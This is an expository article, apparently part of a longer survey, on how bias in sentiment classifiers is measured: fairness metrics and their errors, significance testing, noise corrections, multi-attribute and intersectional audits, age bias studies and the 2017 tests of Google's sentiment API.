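
Czarnowska and colleagues found a related error in a metric called the Disparity Score, which adds up the differences between all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. With three groups the result is still correct, because there are also three pairs. With thirteen groups there are 78 pairs, so the score is six times too high. The preprint of their own paper also contains an error, leaving N out of the counterfactual pairwise formula, but the journal version includes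 it.

### Statistical significance and the size of a gap

The metrics above measure the size of a gap in a particular set of sentences. A significance test estimates how likely a result at least as extreme would be if the classifier did not really distinguish between the groups. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

Each template appears once for every group, so the test should be paired. In the example, the two scores for old people differ by 0.59 because the templates differ. An unpaired test would treat that variation as noise, which could hide a real difference between groups. A paired test uses only the gaps within templates, here 0.31 and 0.07 between young and old. The paired t-test compares the average gap with how much the gaps vary. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the gaps by size, so extreme values have less influence.

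For more than two groups, Czarnowska and colleagues used the Friedman test, which ranks the groups within each template and checks whether some consistently rank higher than others. Both templates in the example have the order young, adult, old. Three groups can appear in six orders, so two templates would agree by chance one time in six, a p-value of 0.17. With two templates and three groups, the test can therefore never be significant at 0.05, however large the gaps between groups.

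If the groups had the same order in each of 60 templates, the p-value would be about 10⁻²⁶, even if every gap were only 0.001, because the test uses only ranks. A tiny p-value therefore shows that a difference is consistent, not that it is large enough to matter. In Czarnowska and colleagues' results, some attributes had very small p-values despite low scores on the metrics.

The p-value can also be far too small if the tester treats sentences made from the same template as independent observations. Czarnowska and colleagues avoided this by averaging over a group's identity terms, which gave one score per group for each template.

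Running many tests raises the risk of a false positive. At a threshold of 0.05, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result even if no real differences exist. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Czarnowska and colleagues report sixteen p-values, so the corrected threshold would be about 0.003. Two of them lie between 0.003 and 0.05 and would no longer count as significant.

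A significant Friedman test also does not identify which groups differ. Comparing every pair of thirteen groups could take 78 more tests, with a corrected significance threshold of about 0.0006. Small but real differences can be hard to detect at that threshold, so it helps to decide in advance which few comparisons matter.

Some newer work reports how often groups differ significantly rather than the size of the differences. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares the meaning of long answers from language models. A score of 0.13 for an attribute means that the answers differed significantly between groups in 13% of cases. Such scores are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but they don't show how large the differences were.

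### Choosing a metric

Czarnowska and colleagues advise against calculating every available metric, and suggest narrowing the choice in three steps:

1. Decide what question the test should answer, and choose the general metric that fits it. To find out whether age matters at all, a multi-group metric is enough. To find out whether old people fare worse than the norm, the tester needs a background metric.
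2. Choose a scoring function based on the harm in question. Labelling a positive sentence about a group as negative may be worse than the reverse error, since it can reinforce a negative stereotype. In that case, the false negative rate or the probability of "negative" would be suitable.
3. Choose a comparison function that suits the score, such as an absolute difference for single numbers or the Wasserstein-1 distance for lists.

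They also suggest adding a significance test where useful, and publishing the results of every chosen metric, whether or not they show bias.

In the age example, a tester worried about bias against old people could use adults as the background and report that, for positive sentences, the probability of "positive" is 0.15 lower on average for old people and their false negative rate is 50% instead of 0%. These figures show the direction, size and practical effect of the gap more clearly than a single combined score of 0.127.

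The harm depends on how people use the classifier. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a toxicity classifier that scores comments containing "gay" too highly. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, topics that involve the word would be harder to discuss. But if moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish acceptable ones immediately, acceptable comments containing "gay" would appear sooner than others. If the website publishes all reviewed comments at the same time, the bias might have no effect on commenters.

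Using only one metric is risky. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a study of face recognition, found that common metrics can give conflicting assessments of the same system, and proposed an index of how much they disagree. The index could show when a single result shouldn't be trusted, but testers would still have to decide which metric matches the harm they care about.

### Measuring sensitivity without swapping words

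Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, propose a metric that doesn't need counterfactual pairs. Accumulated prediction sensitivity measures how much the output would change if the numbers that represent the words changed very slightly:

P = Σₖ Σᵢ wₖ × |∂fₖ/∂xᵢ| × vᵢ

Here fₖ is the probability of label k, and xᵢ is one of the numbers that represent the text. The expression between the vertical bars is the rate at which the probability changes with that number. The weights w determine how much each label counts, and the weights v determine how much each part of the text counts. To measure gender bias, the researchers gave more weight to words that carry information about gender, which they identified with either a fixed list or a second classifier trained to predict gender.

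The metric was tested against human judgements of 1,800 misclassified texts, 900 from each of two datasets. At least three people judged whether each error looked biased. On biographies classified by occupation, the best version of the new metric had a correlation of 0.441 with these judgements, compared with 0.326 for the counterfactual gap. On toxicity labels, the correlations were 0.374 and 0.214.

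Most of the improvement came from the second classifier, which also picked up words that only suggest gender in a given dataset. With the fixed list alone, the correlations were 0.340 and 0.227, barely better than those for the counterfactual gap. The comparison is also not entirely fair to counterfactual tests, because a person looking at one prediction can judge whether the error fits a stereotype but cannot see whether the label would change if the gender did.

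The method also requires access to the inside of the model, which users of a paid online service usually lack. The second classifier needs training data labelled by group, and may be biased itself. Krishna and colleagues warn that the value of P is hard to interpret on its own, so it is only useful for comparing similar models. They tested the method only on gender, and not on sentiment.

### Noise that looks like bias

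Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that random variation tends to inflate common summaries of group differences, including the range, ratio, average absolute deviation and variance. Chance makes some groups' results slightly too high and others slightly too low. These errors do not cancel out, because the summaries count distance in either direction as disparity.

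Sampling error inflates the measured variance between groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the group results. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, and the test has 50 examples per group. The true variance is zero, but each group's measured accuracy has a sampling variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, or a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points, so the groups would appear to differ considerably.

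Subtracting the estimated sampling variance corrects the average result. But bootstrapping, a common way to calculate uncertainty, adds more noise because it resamples the data. In 1,000 simulations of the case above, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value of zero, even with the correction. When Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero. In a test on census data, this double correction also removed seemingly significant differences in true positive rates by race and age.

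Template tests avoid some of this noise because every group appears in the same sentences. But random differences between identity terms remain, especially for groups with only a few terms, and the range between the highest and lowest score can grow but not shrink as a tester adds names. A tester can check for this noise by splitting the terms for a single group into two random halves and measuring the gap between their scores. If that gap is as large as the one between young and old, the test provides little evidence about age bias.

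Scores can also vary between training runs of the same model. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) trained its models from five different random starting points. For each, the researchers resampled 1,000 test documents 10,000 times to calculate an interval for the change in the gap between groups. They counted how many of the five intervals included zero and found no change that was consistent across all the runs, so someone who trained a model only once could have mistaken a chance result for a real one.

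### More than two labels

Many of the metrics were designed for classifiers with two labels, but sentiment classifiers often have three. Czarnowska and colleagues handled this by measuring each label separately, for example comparing "positive" with everything else. A tester who reports only one of these comparisons can miss a bias. If a classifier tends to label neutral sentences about old people negative, for instance, the share labelled positive will not change.

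Grazioso and colleagues calculate the largest gap between any two groups for any label, rather than the gap for a single label. They compared the two methods on data about income and student outcomes, not text. Using a single label usually understated the gap, by up to 0.40, but sometimes overstated it, by up to 0.16. In the income data, the shares of men and women assigned to a category differed by 0.32 in the worst category but by only 0.05 in the category for low income and low education.

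When testers compare the share of sentences given each label, they only need to check every label and report the largest gap. Error rates need more detail, because a positive sentence can be mislabeled as either neutral or negative. A classifier might mislabel equal shares of positive sentences about young and old people, but call the ones about young people neutral and the ones about old people negative. Testers need to compare each kind of error separately to detect this difference.

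However, random variation inflates some measures, including the largest gap, so some of Grazioso and colleagues' higher figures may reflect noise, particularly where combining attributes made some groups small. Testers who report the largest gap should also give the number of examples it is based on and an estimate of its uncertainty.

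## One test applied to seven attributes

Many of the tests described so far cover only gender or race. In 2021, alongside their review of metrics, Czarnowska and colleagues tested the same sentiment classifiers for bias on seven attributes that US anti-discrimination law covers: gender, sexual orientation, religion, nationality, race, age and disability.

### Classifiers, groups and templates

The researchers used two RoBERTa classifiers, both trained on tweets from the competition whose entries Kiritchenko and Mohammad had tested. One labeled tweets as positive or negative and was correct on about 90% of the test tweets. The other also had a neutral label and was correct on about 73%.

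| Attribute | Groups |
|---|---|
| Age | young, adult, old |
| Disability | no disability, unspecified disability, sight, hearing, mobility, physical, short stature, cerebral palsy, epilepsy, Down syndrome, cognitive, mental health, chronic illness |
| Nationality | six bands of countries, sorted by GDP |
| Sexual orientation | asexual, bisexual, heterosexual, homosexual, other |

Race had six groups, gender eight and religion ten. The sentences used explicit terms for each group, such as "woman" or "genderless". The researchers also tested gender separately, using typical women's and men's names.

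Each attribute had 60 templates: 20 negative, 20 neutral and 20 positive. Half were generic, such as "I liked that [identity] writer" and "Being [identity] makes life really hard". The other half were specific to that attribute, such as "[Country] is the worst holiday destination" for nationality.

### Results

Most of the attributes showed some bias. Judged by the metrics, disability was the most affected and nationality the least. Czarnowska and colleagues considered even small differences worrying because the sentiment of the sentences was so obvious.

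The published results for the sentiment classifiers are broken down by group only for gender. The outlier was "cis", which describes people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. The two-class model made far more errors on positive sentences about cis people than on those about other groups, but no more errors on negative sentences. Checking only for false positives (negative sentences classified as positive) would therefore have missed the problem.

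Most people are cis, so this result doesn't fit the simple explanation that classifiers penalise minorities. People seldom use the word "cis" outside discussions about gender, which are often heated, and the model may have learned to associate the word with their tone. Without separate results for the thirteen disability groups, readers can't tell whether the bias was spread across all of them or came from a few.

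The researchers also tested whether the groups differed consistently across templates. They used the Wilcoxon test for names and the Friedman test for everything else.

| Attribute | Number of groups | p-value, two classes | p-value, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 13 | 9.67 × 10⁻³¹ | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Religion | 10 | 1.14 × 10⁻²³ | 8.24 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Gender (explicit terms) | 8 | 1.41 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.80 × 10⁻²⁴ |
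| Nationality | 6 | 1.61 × 10⁻² | 1.45 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Race | 6 | 2.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.44 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sexual orientation | 5 | 2.76 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.49 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Age | 3 | 4.86 × 10⁻² | 4.81 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gender (names) | 2 | 8.72 × 10⁻¹ | 3.05 × 10⁻⁶ |

Disability has the smallest p-value for both models. Excluding the test with names, the largest is for age in the two-class model and race in the three-class model, not nationality. The two rows for gender also show that the result depends on the choice of terms. The two-class model clearly distinguished between explicit gender terms, but the test found no sign that it distinguished between women's and men's names.

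### Whether the attributes can be ranked

It is tempting to read these results as a league table with disability at the top. But the attributes had different numbers of groups, which strongly affects the p-values. The statistic behind the Friedman test is:

χ² = n × (k − 1) × W

Here n is the number of templates, k is the number of groups, and W is Kendall's W, which measures how closely the templates agree on the order of the groups. W is 1 if every template ranks the groups identically and close to 0 if the rankings are random. With 60 templates and a W of 0.3, three groups would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, and thirteen groups about 10⁻³⁹. Age could not have matched disability's p-values even if all 60 templates had ranked its three groups identically.

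W can be worked out from the published p-values, assuming that each test used all 60 templates:

| Attribute | W, two classes | W, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Religion | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Gender (explicit terms) | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Nationality | 0.05 | 0.25 |

On this measure, disability only ties with religion in the two-class model, and sexual orientation scores well above both in the three-class model. If the two-class tests left out the neutral templates, every two-class value would be 50% larger, but the order would be the same. Age rises from almost nothing in the two-class model to nearly the level of gender in the three-class model, although the two classifiers shared an architecture and a source of training data.

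Like a p-value, W doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so these values don't refute the ranking by metrics. But some of the metrics also depend on the number of groups. If groups differed only through random noise, the expected difference between the highest and lowest scores would be about twice as large for thirteen groups as for three. Average gaps don't grow this way, so the number of groups probably doesn't fully explain disability's high scores. The negative meaning of some disability terms may also contribute.

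The attributes are also hard to compare because half of the templates differed by attribute, so an attribute could score low because its sentences were easier to classify. Many of the nationality templates describe places, events or companies rather than people, and some contain strong words such as "worst" or "disaster". When a classifier is already almost certain of its label, changing the country can have little effect on its output. A fairer comparison would use only the 30 generic templates, but the published results combine both halves.

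Nationality's low position is especially doubtful because the researchers pooled countries by GDP. If a classifier favours one country and penalises another in the same band, the two biases partly cancel out. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested countries individually. They had 16 language models classify sentences in four tasks, including sentiment, and compared each country's score with the average for all countries in the same sentence. Across the tasks, Sweden averaged +0.62 and North Korea −1.26, a difference of 1.88. Western countries as a group averaged +0.28 and the Global South −0.05, a difference of 0.33.

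Pooling countries by wealth left some of the pattern in place. In Elbouanani and colleagues' results, the richest countries scored above average and the poorest below average in every task. The 2021 experiment, which used six GDP bands, also found a large gap in a third model, which finds place names in text. But bands hide most of the variation between countries, and tests that use people's names have also found larger effects.

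The 2026 figures still can't show that nationality matters more than the 2021 experiment suggested, because Elbouanani and colleagues divided each score by the standard deviation across countries. A country at +0.62 is well above average relative to the others, but the underlying difference in probability could be large or tiny.

The 2021 experiment is good evidence that both classifiers reacted to explicit terms for most of the attributes, and that they reacted strongly to disability terms. It doesn't support a general ranking of the attributes. A ranking would require the same templates for every attribute, similar numbers of groups and terms, and a way to compare a group such as "epilepsy" with one such as "old", which may not be possible.

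### What combining attributes reveals

Black women can face discrimination that neither race nor gender explains alone, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described with the concept of intersectionality. Testing attributes one at a time can miss this kind of bias because it assumes, for example, that racial bias affects women and men equally.

Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, looked for such effects in models that score the intensity of anger, fear, joy and sadness from 0 to 1. They filled Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates with names typical of women and men from different groups. In English they compared Black with white names, and Latino and Arab names with Anglo ones. They repeated the Latino comparison in Spanish and the Arab comparison in Arabic. They then fitted this equation to each model's scores:

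Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₁X₂

X₁ is 1 if the person belongs to the minority group and 0 otherwise, and X₂ is 1 if the person is a woman and 0 otherwise. The product X₁X₂ is therefore 1 only for minority women. β₁ and β₂ are the separate effects of race and gender, and β₃ is the difference between the total effect for minority women and the sum of those two.

The table applies the equation to the anger scores from three pretrained models. Each number is a difference from sentences about white men.

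| Model | White women | Black men | Black women, if the effects simply added up | Black women, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.021 | +0.008 | −0.013 | −0.041 |
| Multilingual BERT | +0.018 | +0.014 | +0.032 | +0.017 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | +0.003 | −0.001 | +0.002 | −0.002 |

Testing for race alone and gender alone would have underestimated the effect on Black women in BERT and overestimated it in multilingual BERT. All of these effects are small, at most about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two simpler models showed no significant effects in the comparison of Black and white names.

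Câmara and colleagues concluded that all three pretrained models rated sentences about Black women as less angry, the opposite of the "angry Black woman" stereotype. Their conclusion holds for β₃, which is negative in each model. But multilingual BERT still gave Black women higher anger scores than white men, because the separate effects of race and gender outweighed β₃. The researchers warn that the race and gender terms may absorb some of the intersectional bias.

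The wider results are hard to interpret. The researchers estimated 100 values of β₃ across all the models, languages and emotions. Of these, 28 were significant at the 0.05 level, compared with about five expected by chance, but 15 were positive and 13 negative. The p-values may also be too low, since the regression treats sentences from the same template as independent observations. Each group had only ten names, and those for Arab women included "Maria", "Lyn" and "Mila", which an English-language model may not associate with Arabs.

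The models were also rather weak. In English, their scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.37 and 0.60. To study what the networks had learned in pretraining, the researchers left them unchanged and trained only a small network on top. The experiment shows that the combined effect of two attributes isn't always the sum of their separate effects, but it is poor evidence about which combinations fare worst in the classifiers people use.

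Extending this approach to other attributes would be difficult. Combining just the age, disability and sexual orientation groups from the 2021 experiment would produce 195 groups, and many of the resulting sentences would sound very unnatural.

### Audits of newer language models

No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the seven-attribute test with current language models as sentiment classifiers. The closest, *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oliveira, Silva and Fontão, 2025), covers race, gender, sexual orientation and age, but not disability or nationality.

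Three small language models each labeled 100 texts, then labeled them again with each of 21 demographic descriptions added, which gave 2,100 comparisons per model. Before each answer, the system searched a collection of online comments and added the four closest matches to the prompt. The label changed in 30% of comparisons for Llama-3.2-3B, 18% for Mistral-7B and 33% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B.

Oliveira and colleagues report a consistent hierarchy, with race causing the most changes, followed by sexual orientation, gender and age. But they counted each attribute's share of all changes, which depends on how many descriptions it had. Their texts came from an earlier test suite by Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, which also has 21 descriptions. If the lists are the same, the hierarchy mostly reflects the number of descriptions:

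| Attribute | Descriptions in METAL | Share of descriptions | Share of label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | 48% | 47–50% |
| Sexual orientation | 5 | 24% | 23–27% |
| Gender | 3 | 14% | 11–15% |
| Age | 3 | 14% | 8–10% |

Only age clearly departs from its expected share of changes, with fewer per description than the other attributes. The researchers also claim that the search step was the main source of bias, because they found the same hierarchy in the comments the system retrieved. But unequal numbers of descriptions would produce that hierarchy at both stages.

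The percentages of changed labels are also difficult to compare with results from counterfactual pairs. Hyun and colleagues' method adds a description of the person submitting the text, not of someone mentioned in it, and compares the results with those for the same text without a description. Any extra sentence might change a label or the search results, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with the group. A neutral description, such as "a person", would have helped to separate the effect of naming a group from the effect of adding a sentence.

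Other recent audits cover fewer attributes or different tasks. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) had small language models score emotion intensity in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentences, but only for race and gender. For sentences with "displeasing", the smallest model gave an average anger score of 67 for men and 43 for women, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 28 and 31. The sampling setting allowed a lot of random variation, so confirming single gaps like these would take repeated runs.

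*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) asked Llama 405B to name the emotion in a scenario from the perspective of different people. It varied their gender, race, age, religion, physical disability, income and education, separately and in combination. One bias found for a combination of attributes was weaker when the person was a Black woman with a high income. The model had to imagine how someone feels, which is a different task from labelling a text that mentions them.

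*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested only race and ethnicity, but with 19 models, including GPT-5, and 39 yes-or-no questions about short biographies. The results show why bias on even one attribute is hard to summarise in a single score. Compared with white names, Asian names made the models 4.3 percentage points more likely to call someone intelligent, but 3.6 points less likely to call them confident. Black names made the models 3.1 points more likely to call someone hireable, but they were 30.5 points less likely to do so when the same introduction was written in African American Vernacular English instead of Standard American English. An audit that signalled race only through names would have missed this penalty.

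The ranking of attributes also changes with the task. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) asked language models questions about people without enough information to answer them, and measured how often the models gave a stereotyped answer. Bias scores for age, socioeconomic status and physical appearance were among the highest, although age had one of the weakest results in the 2021 experiment. Depending on the model, scores ranged from 4.7 to 29.4 for disability and from 1.2 to 9.2 for sexual orientation.

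## Sentences that mention age or sexual orientation

Czarnowska and colleagues' classifiers were sensitive to mentions of both age and sexual orientation, but the published results don't show which groups got lower scores. Other tests do show this. They include a detailed study of the words "old" and "young" and a series of experiments that began when journalists tried out a Google product in 2017.

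### "Old" and "young" in blog posts

Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, took test sentences from a community of older bloggers, where ageism is a common topic. They sampled 162 sentences containing "old" and kept 121, leaving out sentences about old things ("old movie"), plain statements of age ("32-year-old") and sentences with complicated grammar. They then changed "old", "older" and "oldest" to "young", "younger" and "youngest".

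Fifteen sentiment tools labelled each of the 242 sentences as positive, neutral or negative, which gave 3,630 labels. Nine of the tools were word lists, two were classifiers trained on labelled text, and four were hybrids. All fifteen are older than BERT.

The best-known finding is that sentences with "young" were 66% more likely to get a positive label. It comes from a regression that compares the chances of a positive and a neutral label:

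ln(P(positive) / P(neutral)) = β₀ + β₁Y + β₂C + β₃S + β₄YC + β₅YS

Y is 1 for a "young" sentence and 0 for an "old" one. C is 1 if the tool learned from labelled text, and S is 1 if its developers validated it on social media posts. The last two terms let the effect of "young" differ between types of tool. Raising *e* to a coefficient gives the factor by which the ratio of positive to neutral labels changes. A second equation does the same for negative labels.

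| Term | Positive against neutral (95% interval) | Negative against neutral (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| "Young" instead of "old" | 1.66 (1.30–2.11) | 0.88 (0.68–1.15) |
| Trained on labelled text | 2.56 (1.99–3.29) | 2.73 (2.17–3.45) |
| Validated on social media | 0.51 (0.39–0.65) | 1.14 (0.91–1.42) |
| "Young" × trained | 0.59 (0.42–0.85) | 1.21 (0.87–1.70) |
| "Young" × social media | 0.84 (0.60–1.18) | 0.98 (0.71–1.35) |

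The factor of 1.66 applies to word lists validated on other kinds of text, such as reviews or news. For trained tools validated on such text, the factor is 1.66 × 0.59, or about 0.98, so the effect disappears. None of the changes in negative labels between "old" and "young" is significant.

Díaz and colleagues present the 66% as a result for all fifteen tools, but it applies to only five of them. It is also a change in a ratio, not in a probability. The coefficients imply these shares of positive labels, if the hybrids count as trained tools:

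| Type of tool | Number of tools | "Old" | "Young" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, other text | 5 | 31% | 44% |
| Word list, social media | 4 | 18% | 24% |
| Trained or hybrid, other text | 3 | 40% | 39% |
| Trained or hybrid, social media | 3 | 24% | 20% |

Across all fifteen tools, the share rises from about 28% to 33%, which is still a bias against "old" but a much smaller one than in the headline figure.

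The tools also differed in ways the averages don't show. When the researchers analysed each tool separately, four gave significantly more positive labels to "young" sentences. Sentiwordnet, a hybrid, was about four times as likely to choose positive over negative when a sentence said "young", so other trained or hybrid tools must have had the opposite tendency. With only 121 pairs per tool, the test could have missed smaller biases in the remaining eleven.

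The simplest tools showed the strongest effect, probably because a positive entry for "young" in a word list raises the score of every sentence that contains the word, whatever the context.

The paper and its short version, *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2019), also state that tools validated on social media show more age bias. The regression doesn't support this, because those tools gave fewer positive labels to both "old" and "young" sentences, and the gap between the two was, if anything, smaller.

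Another weakness is that all 121 sentences were originally about old age, and some, such as "Old age is worth waiting for", make little sense with "young" instead of "old". But the researchers found similar results with 558 sentences they wrote themselves, so the choice of blog sentences probably doesn't explain the bias.

### Adjectives that only suggest age

A text can suggest someone's age without stating it. To study this, Díaz and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. Adding and subtracting these lists can produce analogies. In one embedding, "stubborn" − "young" + "old" gives "obstinate", while "stubborn" − "old" + "young" gives "courageous".

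The researchers found "older" and "younger" versions of 500 common adjectives in each of ten embeddings. For comparison, they also found the word closest to each original adjective. They put all of these into three templates, such as "The [adjective] [person] went to the movies", and ran the resulting 135,000 sentences through the same fifteen tools.

Relative to the comparison word, the "older" adjectives made a positive label 0.91 times as likely, and the "younger" adjectives made it 1.09 times as likely. For negative labels, the factors were 1.03 for "older" and 0.94 for "younger". With over two million labels, even these small differences were statistically significant.

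This is weak evidence of bias in the sentiment tools, because "courageous" should score above "obstinate". The bias is in the embeddings, which associate more flattering words with youth, and a classifier built on them could inherit that association. The association seemed strongest in embeddings trained on Twitter and weakest in those trained on Wikipedia, but the embeddings also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

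### Removing tweets with "old" and "young"

For their third experiment, Díaz and colleagues trained classifiers on the data behind Sentiment140, one of the fifteen tools. The data consist of over a million tweets that a program labeled according to their emoticons. The researchers used a simple model that counts the words in a text, ignores their order and gives each word a weight for or against a positive label. They trained it once on all the tweets, once on only the 13,781 that contained "old" or "young", and once on the rest.

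They then tested each version on 169 blog sentences containing "old" and on the same sentences with "young" substituted. The table gives the average probability the model gave to "positive", and how many more "young" than "old" sentences it labelled positive, as a share of the 169 pairs.

| Training tweets | "Old" | "Young" | Gap | Extra positive labels for "young" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.520 | 0.587 | 0.067 | 13.6% |
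| Only those with "old" or "young" | 0.449 | 0.516 | 0.067 | 24.3% |
| All others | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.006 | 1.2% |

Removing less than 1.4% of the tweets cut the gap by about 90%. The first two models had the same gap, but the second produced more label flips, probably because more of its scores were near the 0.5 threshold.

This remedy's success is unsurprising, because a model that only weighs individual words has no weight for a word that was absent from its training data. Swapping "old" for "young" can therefore hardly change its output. The small remaining gap may come from related words, such as "older", if some of them stayed in the training data.

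Removing the tweets therefore made the model ignore the two words. This is harder to do with a network such as BERT, because it has already learned associations with "old" in pretraining, even if no fine-tuning example contains the word. Díaz and colleagues warn that their method may not work for networks that use word order, and that it does not address subtler bias, such as stereotypes expressed without these words.

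The experiment shows where this model's bias came from. The researchers also trained a model on 1,550 tweets with phrases about people, such as "older people" and "young man", and found similar results. This suggests that the bias didn't come just from tweets about old phones and old cars, which the filter included because it caught every use of the word "old".

### Age in newer classifiers

*BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen off-the-shelf sentiment and emotion classifiers, most of them fine-tuned networks. A language model wrote sentences about teenagers, middle-aged people or elderly people, then rewrote each sentence for each of the other two groups. A classifier failed a test case if any two versions got different labels, or scores more than 0.2 apart.

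The classifiers failed 11% of the age cases on average. The lowest rate was 2.3%, for a RoBERTa model from cardiffnlp, and the highest was 23.2%. Newer classifiers can therefore still react to age, though some hardly do. The failure rates don't show whether sentences about older people got lower scores.

A failure is not always harmful. One emotion classifier labeled a sentence about a couple humming along at a concert "admiration" when the couple was middle-aged and "joy" when they were teenagers. Other cases involve sentences that suit only one group, such as one in which a couple sits on a porch with tea and classic music, "a scene reminiscent of a bygone era". A classifier may well treat that scene as less expected of teenagers.

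Language models can lean in different directions on age, depending on the task. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine leaned towards older workers. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 17 models labelled the emotion in images while role-playing a younger or an older person. Thirteen chose unpleasant emotions, mainly sadness and fear, significantly more often in the older role, but a "retired" role with no stated age had much the same effect. Neither task involves judging the sentiment of a text that mentions an old person, so these results don't show whether today's language models repeat the bias of the 2018 tools.

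### Google's sentiment service in 2017

Public attention to sexual orientation bias in sentiment classifiers began in October 2017, when a reporter tried simple statements about identity in Google's Cloud Natural Language API, an online service that scores the sentiment of text from −1 to 1. Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) reports that the service scored "I'm Christian" as positive and "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative. The service also gave negative scores to statements about being homosexual or a gay black woman, while it scored a statement about being a dog as neutral.

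Other outlets then published their own tests, including Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017), Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017) and PinkNews' *Google’s new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017). Their scores were similar but not identical.

| Sentence | Published score |
|---|---|
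| I'm straight | 0 or 0.1 |
| I'm queer | −0.1 |
| I'm gay | −0.2 |
| I'm homosexual | −0.4 |
| I'm a homosexual | −0.5 |

Google apologised and promised to "correct this specific case" and improve its models, but it didn't disclose how it had trained the service. Soon after the first report, Mashable found that the score for "I'm black" had risen from −0.1 to 0, while the score for "I'm a jew" had fallen from −0.1 to −0.2. The outlets may therefore have tested slightly different versions, which could explain the two scores for "I'm straight".

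These few sentences are enough to prove that the problem existed, because none of them expresses a negative feeling and the service still scored some well below others. We can't tell from these tests how large the gap was in ordinary text. In a two-word sentence, the identity term is almost the only information, whereas a product review contains many other words that affect the score. Reporters also had good reason to publish the most striking examples.

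The scores don't show the cause either. Motherboard suggested that the service had learned from the contexts in which people use each word, and pointed out that hate sites tended to write "Jew" where news sites preferred "Jewish". This is plausible, but nobody outside Google could check it without the training data. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told the reporter that the bias was easy to get around for each individual problem, but very difficult to get around systematically.

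### Retests of Google and its competitors

Later tests fit Davis's prediction. In November 2019, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on sentences with the template "I am a [protected group] [noun]", such as "I am a black woman" (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2020). All three services labelled every sentence neutral, and the researchers got similar results in April 2020.

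A version of BERT that the researchers tested on the same sentences did much worse. It labelled them negative whenever the group was "gay", "lesbian", "black" or "atheist", and positive when it was "straight" or "Asian". The model was trained on film reviews labelled only positive or negative, so it had no examples of neutral text. That explains why it didn't label the sentences neutral, but not why it labelled those about straight people positive and those about gay and lesbian people negative.

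Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing such a simple test doesn't make the commercial services fair. The test counted labels, so it could not detect a small score gap within the neutral range. It also used short factual statements, like those that had embarrassed Google two years earlier.

Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023) ran a much larger test in *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*. They put 30 identity terms, alone and in combinations such as "transgender lesbian woman", into ten of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates to make 29,472 sentences. They scored the sentences with services from Google, Amazon and IBM and with three word-list tools. Ungless later wrote in a blog post, *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis* (2023), that the idea came from the 2017 report.

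In Google's service, a sentence now got exactly the same score with or without "gay", "straight", "queer" or "asexual". Amazon's service also appeared to ignore some terms, though not the same ones. Ungless and colleagues suspect that both companies set their systems to ignore a list of common identity terms. Neither company has confirmed this, but it would be hard to get identical scores by retraining a network on better data.

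Less common terms, such as "demisexual" and "same gender loving", still changed the scores. Amazon's service gave "same gender loving", a term some Black people use for their sexual orientation, some of the highest scores, probably because it contains "loving". A tester who tried only "gay" and "straight" would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Ignoring identity terms also has a drawback, because these terms can indicate what other words mean. "Sickening" is usually an insult, but it can be high praise in some queer communities. A classifier that ignores the word "queer" has less evidence of which meaning the writer intended.

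### Higher scores for queer people

Ungless and colleagues expected sentences about queer people to score lower overall, but only one of the six tools scored them lower. Google's average was higher for queer identities (−0.218) than for others (−0.246), as was IBM's (−0.409 against −0.444). Amazon's service gave sentences about queer people a lower probability of being negative (0.552 against 0.614).

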